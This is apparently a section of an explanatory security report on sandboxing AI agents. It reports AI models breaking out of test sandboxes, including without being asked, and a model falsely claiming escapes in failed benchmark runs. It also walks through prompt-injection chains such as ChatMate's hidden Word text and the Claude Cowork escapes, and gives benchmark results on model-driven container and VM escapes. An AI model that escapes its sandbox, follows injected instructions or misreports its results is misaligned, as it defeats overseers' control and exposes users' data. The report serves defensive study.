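Separate kernels no longer seem too slow for short jobs. According to Prediction Guard, a Firecracker microVM starts in about 125 milliseconds and needs about 5 MB of memory, not counting what the guest itself uses. Ghosh gives a start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If the invoice company started 200 microVMs one after another, it would wait a total of 25 seconds at 125 milliseconds each, or a minute at 300 milliseconds each. Running all 200 at once would take about 1 GB of memory beyond what the guests use.

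These figures exclude the time spent preparing each machine's files. In Ghosh's tests, downloading the software package, starting a machine and running the 13 checks took 28.5 seconds in total. A company can prepare the package once and reuse it, or keep started machines ready. Podala Narasimha describes a Kubernetes project, Agent Sandbox, that keeps machines ready in this way.

| Mechanism | What it shares with the host | What kind of bug breaks it | Start-up time and running cost | Typical use |
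|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | A kernel bug or a flaw in the software that starts containers | 0.9 seconds for start-up and ten commands in Pydantic's Docker test; little slowdown afterwards | Web services and code from trusted developers |
| gVisor | A small set of the kernel's system calls | A bug in gVisor, usually followed by one in the host's kernel | No guest kernel to start; slower for programs that make many system calls | claude.ai and Google's Kubernetes service |
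| Firecracker microVM | The processor, the hypervisor and a few virtual devices | A bug in the hypervisor or a virtual device, usually after an attack on the guest kernel | About 125 milliseconds and 5 MB, according to Prediction Guard | AWS Lambda, E2B and Vercel Sandbox |
| Kata Containers | The processor, the hypervisor, virtual devices and often a folder | A bug in the hypervisor, a virtual device or the program that shares the folder | A guest kernel starts for each pod; the cost depends on the hypervisor | Untrusted code on Kubernetes, including Microsoft's service |

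The bugs in the table concern escape from the sandbox to the host. Data can still leave over the network, as it did from AWS's code interpreter. Prasakis treats a sandbox's connections to the host and to the outside world as separate boundaries, because a sandbox may be strong at one and weak at the other.

### Four faults that recur

Kernel bugs affect all of these designs. In a container, code that exploits the kernel gains control of the host, whereas in a microVM it gains control only of the guest, which may contain nothing beyond the current supplier's invoices. That benefit disappears if the designers relied on the guest kernel to protect something else, such as a shared folder that only the guest's administrator is supposed to open.

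A program with excessive privileges may not need a kernel bug to escape its container. Container software offers a privileged mode, which removes most restrictions so that trusted maintenance programs can manage the host. A program in such a container may be able to open the host's disk as a device and read it block by block, including the password file, even though the namespace hides that file's path. Podala Narasimha describes privileged pods and shared host folders as among the most direct ways to get from a compromised pod to the host, and recommends a standard Kubernetes policy that forbids both.

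The danger of an administrator account depends on what the account can use. Bernard's test of Copilot's sandbox showed that such an account is not always an excessive privilege. Kubernetes can automatically put an access token in a pod. An invoice program doesn't need this token, and hostile code could use it to give instructions to the system that runs all the pods.

A third common fault is sharing host folders with the sandbox. This lets a user's program work on files without copying them, but code in the sandbox can then read everything in the folder without exploiting a vulnerability, and can change it if the company has granted write access. Sharing a folder one level too high may also expose passwords and program settings.

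Ghosh's system avoids a live shared folder. The host copies the project's files to a read-only virtual disk, leaving out files that usually contain credentials. The agent writes its changes to a second disk, and the host receives them as a list of proposed edits that it can accept or refuse file by file. For the invoice pipeline, a disk with one supplier's files and a separate place for the finished report would also avoid a live shared folder.

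The last fault is a host service that the sandbox can reach. Sandboxes need some services on the host to start programs, deliver files or relay network traffic. If a service accepts requests it should refuse, an attacker can use its permissions to act outside the sandbox. The clearest case is Docker's control channel. If a developer makes it available inside a container, code there can instruct Docker to start a new container with full access to the host. Docker is working as designed, so there is no software flaw to patch. The Copilot attack described in the next section also involved a service outside the sandbox.

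Cloud platforms' credential services, like the one Unit 42 found in AWS's interpreter, raise a similar problem. Ghosh's proxy, the program on the host that handles outgoing connections, refuses these services' internal addresses even if they are on the allowlist. But a proxy also has to interpret data that an attacker may control. Ghosh tested the code that does this by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs, found nine faults and fixed them all. A small service with few functions is easier to check than one that can start any program as any user.

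### SharedRoot and the files on a Mac

Two disclosures in July 2026 about Anthropic's Claude Cowork involved several of these faults. Cowork's virtual machine never covered everything the agent did. According to Anthropic, code that Claude writes runs in a Linux virtual machine, but the software that handles the conversation runs directly on the computer. That software also reads and writes files in folders the user has connected, subject to a permission system. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* adds that Claude also controls the mouse and keyboard from outside the virtual machine.

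Researchers at Accomplish AI called their attack SharedRoot. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that it let Cowork read files across the Mac running the virtual machine, including SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers, and cloud credentials. According to Techzine, Cowork could also change files outside the folder the user had assigned to it.

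The attacking code first exploited CVE-2026-46331, a Linux kernel bug with a severity of 7.8 out of 10, to become administrator inside the virtual machine. It then used a connection, intended only for that administrator, that gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's file system. When the code tried to open a private file, the virtual machine's kernel passed the request to the Mac, which opened the real file.

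SharedRoot exploited a bug in the kernel inside the virtual machine. It didn't need to break the hypervisor, Apple's virtualisation software, which kept the guest's memory separate from the Mac's. The serious mistake was sharing more of the Mac's file system than the assigned folder. If the virtual machine had received only that folder, the same kernel bug would have given the attacker control of just the guest and the folder.

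An attacker would first have had to make Cowork run the hostile code. PromptArmor had shown in January that a Word file could get Cowork to upload a user's documents, so a file was a plausible starting point. But the model might have refused to run a kernel exploit, which is a stranger request than uploading a file. The attacker could try to disguise the program as a necessary part of the job, but SharedRoot doesn't show how often that would work.

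Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million people who used Cowork locally on Macs had been exposed, meaning that their installations might have been vulnerable, not that their data had been stolen. Techzine reports that Linux developers patched the kernel bug in mid-June and that Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. The patch prevents attackers from using this bug to become administrator, but another kernel bug could let them do so on any machine with the same shared file system. Running Cowork in the cloud removes its direct connection to the Mac's disk but doesn't protect documents that a user sends there for it to work on.

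In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic says it aims to set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach. For example, credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter. Anthropic says this should hold whether the cause is a user, an attacker or an unexpected decision by the model. On the Macs in question, the credentials were not stored in the virtual machine, but code that became administrator there could fetch them. The design therefore fell short of Anthropic's aim even though the hypervisor worked.

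### Armadin's chain on Windows

The security company Armadin published its attack on Claude Cowork on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the company gained administrator rights in Cowork's virtual machine and switched off the machine's network restrictions. Armadin's code started on Windows and entered the virtual machine from there, although the headline gives the impression that it broke out of the machine into Windows.

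Cowork installs a Windows service that sends commands to the virtual machine. The service checks the digital signature of any program that connects, so that only Anthropic's software can use it. Armadin could not forge the signature, so it got a genuine Anthropic program to load Armadin's code, which the service accepted as part of that program.

After accepting the connection, the service also failed to check two settings before passing them on. The first set the account a command ran under inside the virtual machine, so Armadin could choose the administrator account. The second could replace the command's allowlist of websites with permission to contact any site. Administrator rights also allowed the code to leave the smaller sandbox that Cowork creates inside the virtual machine for each session. Armadin used this access to send the virtual machine's password file to an outside server.

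The code escaped from the session sandbox into the rest of the virtual machine, but the attack did not break Hyper-V, the Windows hypervisor. The service failed to control who could give commands and which commands they could give.

Armadin reported the problem on 20 March. Four days later, Anthropic replied that the problem did not qualify as a vulnerability, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the Windows computer. Armadin said it had confirmed the attack on Claude Desktop version 1.9255.2.0, and SiliconANGLE reports no fix.

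Anthropic's argument is convincing for hostile documents. A supplier who sends an invoice has no code running on the recipient's computer, and Armadin did not show a way to start the attack from inside the virtual machine. An attacker who already has code running on the computer can usually read the user's documents and send them out without using Cowork, so administrator rights in the virtual machine may add very little.

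Still, virtual machines can give an intruder a place to hide. Armadin says that companies' security software has difficulty monitoring activity inside virtual machines, which used to be mainly a tool for developers. An intruder who moved into Cowork's machine might therefore go unnoticed for longer. The intruder might also be able to interfere with Claude's other work, because the service relied on each connected program to use only its own session. Anthropic did build the service to keep out other programs on the same computer. Otherwise, the signature check would have had little purpose.

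The flaw is better described as a weakness in a local service than as an escape from a virtual machine. Companies that don't need Cowork can remove the service by uninstalling Claude Desktop, as Armadin recommends. Anthropic could reduce the risk for everyone else by having the service reject the two settings unless it created them.

The same objection would not apply to SharedRoot. That attack started with code inside the virtual machine, where Cowork is supposed to run code that might be hostile, and reached files on the Mac. Someone opening a stranger's document needs protection from attacks in this direction, from the virtual machine to the host.

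### What the official advice recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice applies to agents that act with considerable independence, which would include an invoice pipeline running overnight.

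Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC says agents should always operate in a sandbox. The NCSC sets out a scale of isolation, from an agent running alongside other work with no separation to one running on dedicated hardware. For particularly risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment into which the company has already copied the necessary tools and information.

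Virtual machines on one computer share its processor, and researchers have repeatedly found processor flaws that let one program infer another's data. No hypervisor can remove this risk completely, but dedicated hardware addresses it. Such attacks are difficult, and the invoice company would rarely need a separate computer for each supplier. A cloud provider whose customers include banks and their competitors has more reason to consider dedicated hardware.

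NVIDIA's AI security team advises developers to use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, and lists microVMs, Kata Containers and full virtual machines as options. Podala Narasimha would accept either gVisor or Kata for code that a model has written. The options differ partly in how much an attacker must break. gVisor handles the program's requests and exposes less of the host's kernel than a container does, but it lacks the hardware-enforced boundary that a virtual machine has around its guest kernel.

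A microVM is the safer default for the invoice company when it processes files from strangers. gVisor is a reasonable alternative where the company can't run virtual machines, as on some cloud servers. An ordinary container is harder to justify, because one bug in a large, constantly changing kernel could let a supplier's code take over the whole host.

The NCSC also advises organisations to use several layers of isolation and to check their settings regularly. It warns that agents might find weaknesses in their own controls, a danger that a later section examines. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, concludes that one layer is not enough for high-stakes work. A second layer helps most when it doesn't depend on the first. In SharedRoot, both protections depended on the guest kernel, which was supposed to restrict the hostile program and guard the connection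 to the Mac's files, so one bug defeated both.

Checking settings would have helped Cowork more than a stronger hypervisor. A tester could start with administrator rights inside the virtual machine, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually gain them through a kernel bug, and list every file and service accessible from there. On the affected Macs, that list would have included the user's SSH keys. The invoice company can run the same test on its own sandbox before it accepts any supplier's files, and repeat it whenever it updates the software.

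## How did a Word document lead to control of the machine behind Microsoft 365 Copilot?

On 6 August 2026, Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of data security company Rubrik, published ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A user uploads a Word document and asks Copilot to fill in the missing details. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot run code, which escapes the sandbox and takes control of the machine underneath. An outsider can then type questions into the user's Copilot and read the answers. The attack had to get past six barriers. Microsoft fixed the flaws in the sandbox and the host before Lahav published.

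### The service behind Copilot's sandbox

Copilot runs its Python in Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a service that Microsoft also sells to other companies. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* describes the sessions as short-lived environments that Azure supplies from a pool. Chu (2024), in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*, said Copilot used more than 400,000 of them a day. Each conversation had its own session, isolated by Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview*, sessions are isolated from each other and from the host.

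Lahav discovered partway through the research that Copilot used this service, and rented it through a personal Azure account. The rented sandbox contained the same files and programs, and an attack Lahav had developed in Copilot worked there unchanged. Lahav could then experiment with ordinary scripts instead of getting Copilot to run each test. A criminal could have done the same, without sending Copilot anything suspicious until the attack was ready.

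The flaws also affected more than Copilot because the sandbox was shared. InfoQ (2026) reports that Azure Logic Apps, which companies use to automate business processes, can now run model-written code in dynamic sessions. A company could therefore build its invoice pipeline on the same kind of sandbox without using Copilot.

### From the document to control of the container

Lahav's document looked like a routine business letter, with instructions hidden behind a white rectangle. The first boundary was the model's ability to distinguish the user's request from the contents of the file. Copilot was supposed to treat the letter as material to work on, but it followed the hidden text as if it were part of the request. Lahav says that an email, as in EchoLeak, or any other form of prompt injection could have delivered the instructions instead of a Word file.

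Copilot also has a safety check that refuses code that appears to examine the sandbox. The check relied on the code's apparent purpose, so Lahav could get forbidden code past it by making the purpose look harmless. Copilot detected this only in rare cases. Apparent purpose is a poor guide to what a program will do when an attacker has influenced the code.

Inside the container, the code ran under an ordinary account. The script that started the sandbox's programs ran with administrator rights, but the ordinary account could edit it. Azure kept resetting the sandbox during Lahav's early attempts to exploit this. Lahav then rebuilt the environment on a separate virtual machine, found the mistake in the attack, and gained full control of the container by changing the script.

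Eye Security had also gained full control of Copilot's container in 2025, through a different permissions mistake. Bernard reported the mistake on 18 April, the same month Microsoft added the Python sandbox. Microsoft told Eye Security on 25 July that it had fixed the flaw, which it rated moderate. Only flaws rated important or critical qualified for a bounty, so Eye Security received an acknowledgement but no money. The rating seems fair, because Bernard had found nothing useful to do with the access.

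Bernard thought an escape was impossible because Microsoft had patched every known way out of the container. Lahav's escape used a previously unknown flaw in a program outside the container, which a test of known escapes would have missed. It is unclear whether code in the sandbox could already reach that program in 2025.

Administrator rights gave Lahav little of direct value, because the container held nothing worth stealing beyond what the user had uploaded and its network was closed. But the rights allowed Lahav to capture the sandbox's network traffic, which showed that Copilot was using dynamic sessions.

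### The service on the host

From the start, Lahav had noticed a program that accepted requests from the sandbox but answered each one with an error. It turned out to be part of Azure Container Runtime, software that lets a machine start a container before all its files have arrived. The program ran on the host with administrator rights and did not check who sent the requests.

Such a service can be safe if only trusted software can reach it. A container normally has its own network namespace, so it can't contact services that listen only for requests from the host. But Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* says that an attacker could reach this service, which was "not intended for unauthenticated access", from a container that shared the host's network. The service trusted every local request, and the sandbox's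 requests counted as local, so the boundary between container and host failed.

The service stored settings under names that the caller chose. It used each name as a file path without checking that the path was inside the intended folder. Lahav realised this early but couldn't see which disk the service was writing to, and assumed it belonged to another isolated container. Having no practical use for the flaw, Lahav worked on something else for about a month.

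The service's error messages revealed whether a particular file existed. Some of the files it confirmed are normally found on a cloud virtual machine and not in a container, so the service had to be writing to the host. It also failed to check the text it put into its files. By combining these flaws, Lahav could write almost any content to the host as an administrator, and used this to make the host run a program.

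The attack also used the sandbox's folder for uploaded files, which was stored on the host's disk and could be used from both the host and the sandbox. Lahav's program on the host and the code in the sandbox exchanged messages through this folder. The previous section listed live shared folders like this one among common faults, but here the folder alone would not have allowed an escape.

### What held, and how the attack got around it

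Every direct attempt to get past the sandbox's network block failed. Code inside had no internet access, and the DNS lookups that leaked data from AWS's interpreter did not work here. Requests to Azure's internal credential service and to a dozen known DNS servers all timed out. Lahav also could not communicate with other Copilot sessions, in the same account or a different one.

After escaping to the host, Lahav looked for other customers' containers and found none, because the machine was running only Lahav's. The host was itself a virtual machine, probably enclosed by the Hyper-V hypervisor, which Lahav didn't report breaking. That would explain why the attack could take over the host without reaching anyone else's data. In Lahav's tests, Microsoft kept sessions isolated from each other, as it had promised, but didn't keep its promise to isolate them from the host.

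Unlike the sandbox, the host had internet access, because it needed to download container files and communicate with Azure's management systems. Microsoft had applied the network block only to the sandbox, a design that relied on hostile code never running on the host. Once it did, data could pass from the sandbox to the host through the shared folder, and from there to the attacker's server. Lahav later realised that an attacker who controlled the host could probably also have switched on the sandbox's own internet access.

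Lahav first used the connection to copy documents as they arrived in the upload folder. This could steal only what users uploaded to the attacked session, such as a spreadsheet they wanted Copilot to analyse. For about a week, Lahav thought the attack could do nothing more.

### Remote prompt execution

Copilot can search a user's mail, calendar, chats and files, but it does so outside the sandbox, using the user's permissions. Controlling the host didn't give Lahav those permissions. However, the output of every program in the sandbox goes back to the model, and a model can treat output as if it were instructions.

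The hidden text in the document made this mistake more likely by telling Copilot to follow instructions in the program's output and return the results to the sandbox. The attacker could now send a question to the host, and it would pass through the shared folder and the sandbox to Copilot. If the question was about recent emails, Copilot searched the mailbox and sent its answer back the same way. The attacker could read the answer and keep asking questions until Copilot reached its turn limit.

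Rubrik Zero Labs calls this remote prompt execution. An attacker repeatedly sends prompts to someone else's logged-in assistant, reads the replies and adapts the next prompt, without the victim doing anything more. The name echoes the older term "remote code execution". In ChatMate, the attacker needed the code to create a connection, but stole most of the data through prompts. The mail system worked as designed, because the requests came from an assistant that had permission to read the user's mail.

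An attacker who can only send a file must guess in advance what is worth stealing. With remote prompt execution, the attacker could ask for a list of recent subject lines, notice a message about an acquisition and then ask for the whole thread. Moving files to a safer folder would not help if Copilot could still search that folder for the user.

Joe Hladik, the head of Rubrik Zero Labs, said an attacker could get control of hundreds or thousands of a company's files, or many more (Villamil, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*). That is plausible if the victim can open many shared folders. But the attacker would have only the victim's permissions, and the turn limit would restrict how much one conversation could reveal.

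The damage also depends on the assistant's tools. If the invoice company had used dynamic sessions with a model that could only run code, the same escape would have exposed the invoices in the session and let the attacker change the report. The attacker could have sent prompts to the model, but it would have had no mailbox to search.

### Where the chain could have been broken

Blocking any one of the six links would have stopped the attack as Lahav built it, though some defences would have been easier to get around than others.

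| Link | Boundary that failed | Change that would have broken the chain | What an attacker might try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Between the user's request and the document | Giving the model only the text that a reader can see | Put the instructions in visible text |
| Check on code | Between permitted and forbidden programs | Restricting what the program can do while it runs, whatever its purpose | Stay within the restrictions and use a permitted action |
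| Startup script | Between the ordinary and administrator accounts | Preventing the ordinary account from editing the script | Contact the host service from the ordinary account |
| Host service | Between the container and the host | Giving the container its own network and making the service check who is calling | Look for a flaw in the kernel or another service |
| Host's internet access | Between the host and the attacker's server | Letting the host contact only the services it needs | Use an account at one of those services |
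| Program output | Between data and instructions | Blocking searches of mail and files while Copilot works on an outsider's document | Steal or alter the files in the session |

Fixing the startup script might not have stopped an attacker who already knew about the host service. Lahav could contact the service before gaining administrator rights, although the published chain used them. The permissions fix would have mattered more during the research, because Lahav needed administrator rights to capture the traffic that identified dynamic sessions.

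The host service was the best place to stop the attack. Putting the container on a separate network would have prevented hostile code from contacting the service, whatever bugs the service had, without relying on a model to recognise an attack. But this would only have closed the route to the host. A hidden instruction could still have made Copilot give the user a false answer.

### Reprompt and a later attack on Copilot Cowork

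Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an earlier attack in which an attacker's server kept sending instructions to a victim's Copilot. The attack affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that contained a prompt, and Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. The prompt made Copilot contact the attacker's server, which replied with another instruction. Each new web request sent the attacker more information, such as the victim's location or a summary of their last conversation.

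Copilot had a safeguard against such leaks, but it checked only the first web request. In one test, the safeguard removed a secret phrase from that request but let it through in the next. The attack could continue after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Reprompt and ChatMate both turned one hidden or disguised prompt into a continuing exchange. Reprompt used web access that Copilot was supposed to have, so Microsoft could have stopped it by checking every request or turning that access off. ChatMate started in a sandbox with no internet access and created a connection by taking over the host.

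Rubrik Zero Labs calls ChatMate the first documented case of remote prompt execution. This is true only in a fairly narrow sense, because Reprompt's server also adapted its instructions to Copilot's replies. Lahav acknowledges that the two are closely related, but says that a person controlled ChatMate, could type any prompt and saw Copilot's complete answers, whereas Varonis demonstrated a series of requests managed by a server.

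PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a third attack, which achieved similar control without an escape to the host. Copilot Cowork's sandbox also blocked network access, but it could send requests to an outside service that copied files from web addresses, including ones the attacker chose. The attacker could therefore use the service to deliver commands and to receive stolen data as part of a later address.

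In that attack, code in the sandbox could use Cowork's connections to mail and files directly, so the attacker didn't need the model to follow each new instruction. Clicking the stop button didn't end the attack, because background programs kept running. PromptArmor delivered the code in a skill (a package of instructions and scripts) that a user had found online, but says a prompt injection could also have started the attack. It reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

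The Cowork and ChatMate attacks both got around a network block by using something outside the sandbox that still had internet access. In Cowork, the attacker only had to misuse a file service, whereas Lahav had to take over the host. Both systems would have passed a test that tried to open a website from inside the sandbox.

### How strong the evidence is

Lahav recorded the complete ChatMate attack after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so Lahav simulated the internet connection to the attacker. Lahav says that everything else in the recording is real. The recording doesn't show a whole conversation travelling over a real connection, but Lahav had earlier sent uploaded documents out through the host, which is good evidence that the connection worked.

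Lahav also gives no success rate. The escape begins only if the victim uploads the document and asks Copilot to work on it, Copilot follows the hidden instructions, and the safety check lets the code through. A criminal could send the document to many people, but the published evidence doesn't show how many attempts the attack would need.

Lahav reported the startup script and the host service to Microsoft on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the script on 19 March and the escape in mid-April, about two months after the report, and paid a $48,000 bounty. Villamil dates the patch to mid-March, which roughly matches the first fix but not the second.

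Microsoft gave the escape a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and rated it critical on its own scale. The score applies to an attacker who can already run code in a suitable container, so it doesn't measure how easily a Word document could deceive Copilot. The Microsoft Security Response Center recorded no exploitation when it published the flaw on 9 June. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists none in its assessment, which appears in MITRE's *Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

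Both records describe a flaw in Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's product for running containers, and neither mentions Copilot. The vulnerable service also ran on customers' own Kubernetes machines if they used the feature that starts containers early. An attacker could have exploited it there through an ordinary web application with no AI, if the application had a bug that let the attacker choose where it sent requests. Microsoft repaired Copilot's sandbox, but Azure Kubernetes Service customers have to install the update on their own machines.

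## How well can current AI models break out of a sandbox themselves?

Lahav had to work out the escape from Copilot's sandbox in advance by practicing on a rented copy. If the model could find an escape itself, an attacker would only need to state a goal in a hostile file, such as reading a certain file on the host. The attacker wouldn't have to supply an exploit or know what kind of sandbox the company uses, because the model could examine it from the inside and try one approach after another, at the company's expense.

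The best models can already escape from containers that have known weaknesses. In one experiment, a model specialised in security also broke out of an ordinary virtual machine, but not out of a Firecracker microVM.

### A container inside a virtual machine

The main evidence on containers comes from SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In each of its 18 tasks, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues planted a known weakness in a container or in the software around it (*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). They ran the container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine.

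The virtual machine stands in for the host. Each model can run commands in the container, usually with administrator rights. It is told to escape but not told which weakness is present. To succeed, it has to read a file stored on the virtual machine and submit the exact text, so claiming to have escaped isn't enough. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed to have escaped in 87% of its failed runs.

Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them. The six tasks at levels 1 and 2 take half an hour at most. Some of them involve two faults described earlier, privileged containers and access to Docker's control channel. The seven tasks at level 3 require knowledge of a specific flaw or several steps, and one of them uses the runc flaw from Leaky Vessels. The five hardest tasks take up to two hours.

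### From half the runs to every task

In the first round, each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5.

These figures imply that Opus 4.5 had little difficulty with the easy tasks. If it escaped in all 30 runs at levels 1 and 2 and in 14 of the 35 at level 3, its total would be 44 escapes in 90 runs, or 49%. Many runs cost only about a dollar.

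GPT-5.2 scored 27%, lower than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made it a weaker agent. But GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failed runs and used refusal language in about 46% of all its runs, so reluctance may explain part of the drop. The benchmark's instructions told every model that it was helping an ethical security company and had permission. An attacker could put the same claim in an invoice, but a model would have less reason to believe it there.

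Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. The paper compares this with 56% for Opus 4.5, although it reports 49% elsewhere. It doesn't explain the difference, but 10 of 18 tasks is 56%, so the higher figure is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, and the lower one is the share of its runs that succeeded.

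The table compares successful runs. The percentages for the last three models follow from the number of failures in 90 runs each.

| Model | Token limit per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
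| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

Some of the improvement may come from the larger budget, because success rates in the first round rose steadily as models used more tokens. But Mythos Preview's 84% understates its ability, because in all 14 of its failed runs the sandbox crashed while the model was attempting an exploit. The researchers counted crashes as failures because a crash stops the agent and would attract attention in a real system. An unattended pipeline that restarts automatically after a crash would give the model another attempt.

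The paper's results stop with models from spring 2026, and the public tasks can no longer show much improvement. Evidence on later models is indirect. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Finding a flaw is only part of an escape, but SandboxEscapeBench suggests it is often the slow part. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, though GPT-5 gained little. Someone who knew of a weakness in the invoice company's sandbox might therefore make an escape more likely by mentioning it in the file, even if they couldn't write an exploit.

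### What a well-kept container changes

The benchmark tests containers with known weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often real containers have them. Some of its kernel flaws date from 2016 and 2017, and Linux developers fixed them long ago. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape in the first round used a flaw that was already public. A company that updates its software and doesn't use privileged containers would avoid most of the weaknesses in the public tasks.

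Even specialists who are building a test of sandboxes can misconfigure one. While developing the benchmark, the researchers discovered and closed four unintended ways out that models had found. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine.

The models also worked without anyone monitoring them. In the invoice pipeline, a monitor might notice that a program meant to add up a column was examining the kernel. Limiting run length would help less against the easy escapes, because most successful attempts in the first round took fewer than 25 messages.

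SandboxEscapeBench did not test escapes from virtual machines. It advises developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient and cites NCSC guidance that recommends a hypervisor as the minimum.

### Trail of Bits' case against virtual machines

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough either. The company's Artem Dinaburg asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine and read a file on the Linux computer hosting it. The virtual machine ran on KVM and QEMU, which is a program that imitates many kinds of computer hardware.

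Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but SandboxEscapeBench would have counted the first attempt as a failure because it froze the computer before the model could read the file. The model had tried to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier, and Dinaburg then installed the update.

In the second attempt, the model escaped by combining two flaws in the virtual machine's networking software. Developers had already fixed both, but the fixes had not reached Dinaburg's version of Linux, whose maintainers favour stability over new releases.

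Dinaburg next installed the latest QEMU and networking software and removed features that the virtual machine didn't need. Over about 12 hours, the model found several previously unknown flaws. It escaped by combining three of them with an older kernel flaw whose fix was also missing from Dinaburg's system. By the time Trail of Bits published its account in August, developers had fixed one of the three new flaws, and Trail of Bits had reported the other two.

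Dinaburg concludes that companies should treat capable agents like well-resourced, persistent human attackers. The third attempt strongly supports this, because installing every available update would not have removed all the flaws involved. But the model had advantages that a hijacked model processing invoices in a sandbox without network access would lack. The tested model started on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, so it could examine the host directly. It could also download source code and research papers, and Dinaburg restarted the computer whenever it froze.

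The company also chooses the model, not the attacker. GPT 5.6-Cyber is built for security work, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block requests to write exploits and pass them to an older model, as Pogorelec reports. An attacker might get past such safeguards, but Dinaburg's test doesn't measure how often that would happen.

The title is also broader than the results. When Dinaburg ran the model against Firecracker, the model froze the machine by exploiting kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it did not escape. Dinaburg thinks it might have succeeded with more time, but still recommends Firecracker or something similar. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against general-purpose virtual machines than against the microVM that would suit the invoice company.

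### Can defenders fix the flaws first?

A model can exploit only flaws that exist, however capable it is. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix those flaws first, which is the best reply to Trail of Bits. Faster updates would have removed the flaws that Dinaburg's first two attempts relied on.

Mozilla's experience with Firefox partly supports this reply. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round of searching with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so the earlier rounds had evidently missed many bugs. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate a hack by AI agents, calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle". A sandbox that works today may have to contain much more capable agents within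 six months.

Fixing bugs is more promising for Firecracker than for QEMU, because Firecracker has fewer devices to check. For this to work, companies also have to install the fixes, and Dinaburg, a security specialist, was running software that lacked several of them.

Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* argues that isolation is a matter of degree. Edera sells isolation software, but Dinaburg's results fit its view. The model was ready to attack the outdated system after about an hour, needed far longer for the updated one, and didn't escape from Firecracker. If the invoice company ended each run after ten minutes and deleted the sandbox, a model would have to start again every time.

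Designers can also plan for the agent to take over its whole virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the network rules, passwords and activity log in a second virtual machine. The processor's hardware separates the two machines from each other and from the host. Even if the agent controls the first machine's kernel, it still has to send every file and network request through the second machine, which can refuse the request.

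Airlock would not stop an attacker who uploads data to their own account at an approved service, because its guarantees exclude the misuse of permitted services. It is also only a prototype. In tests on a development board, file performance fell by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more.

### When nobody asks for an escape

Models have also crossed a sandbox's limits without an attacker or a user asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The sandbox's allowlist permitted connections to a package proxy, a server that relays software downloads. GitLab (2026) explains that a flaw in this proxy gave the agent internet access. A stronger virtual machine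 would not have helped, because the egress control allowed connections to a server the agent could exploit. An invoice pipeline that lets its sandbox download packages through a proxy could have the same weakness.

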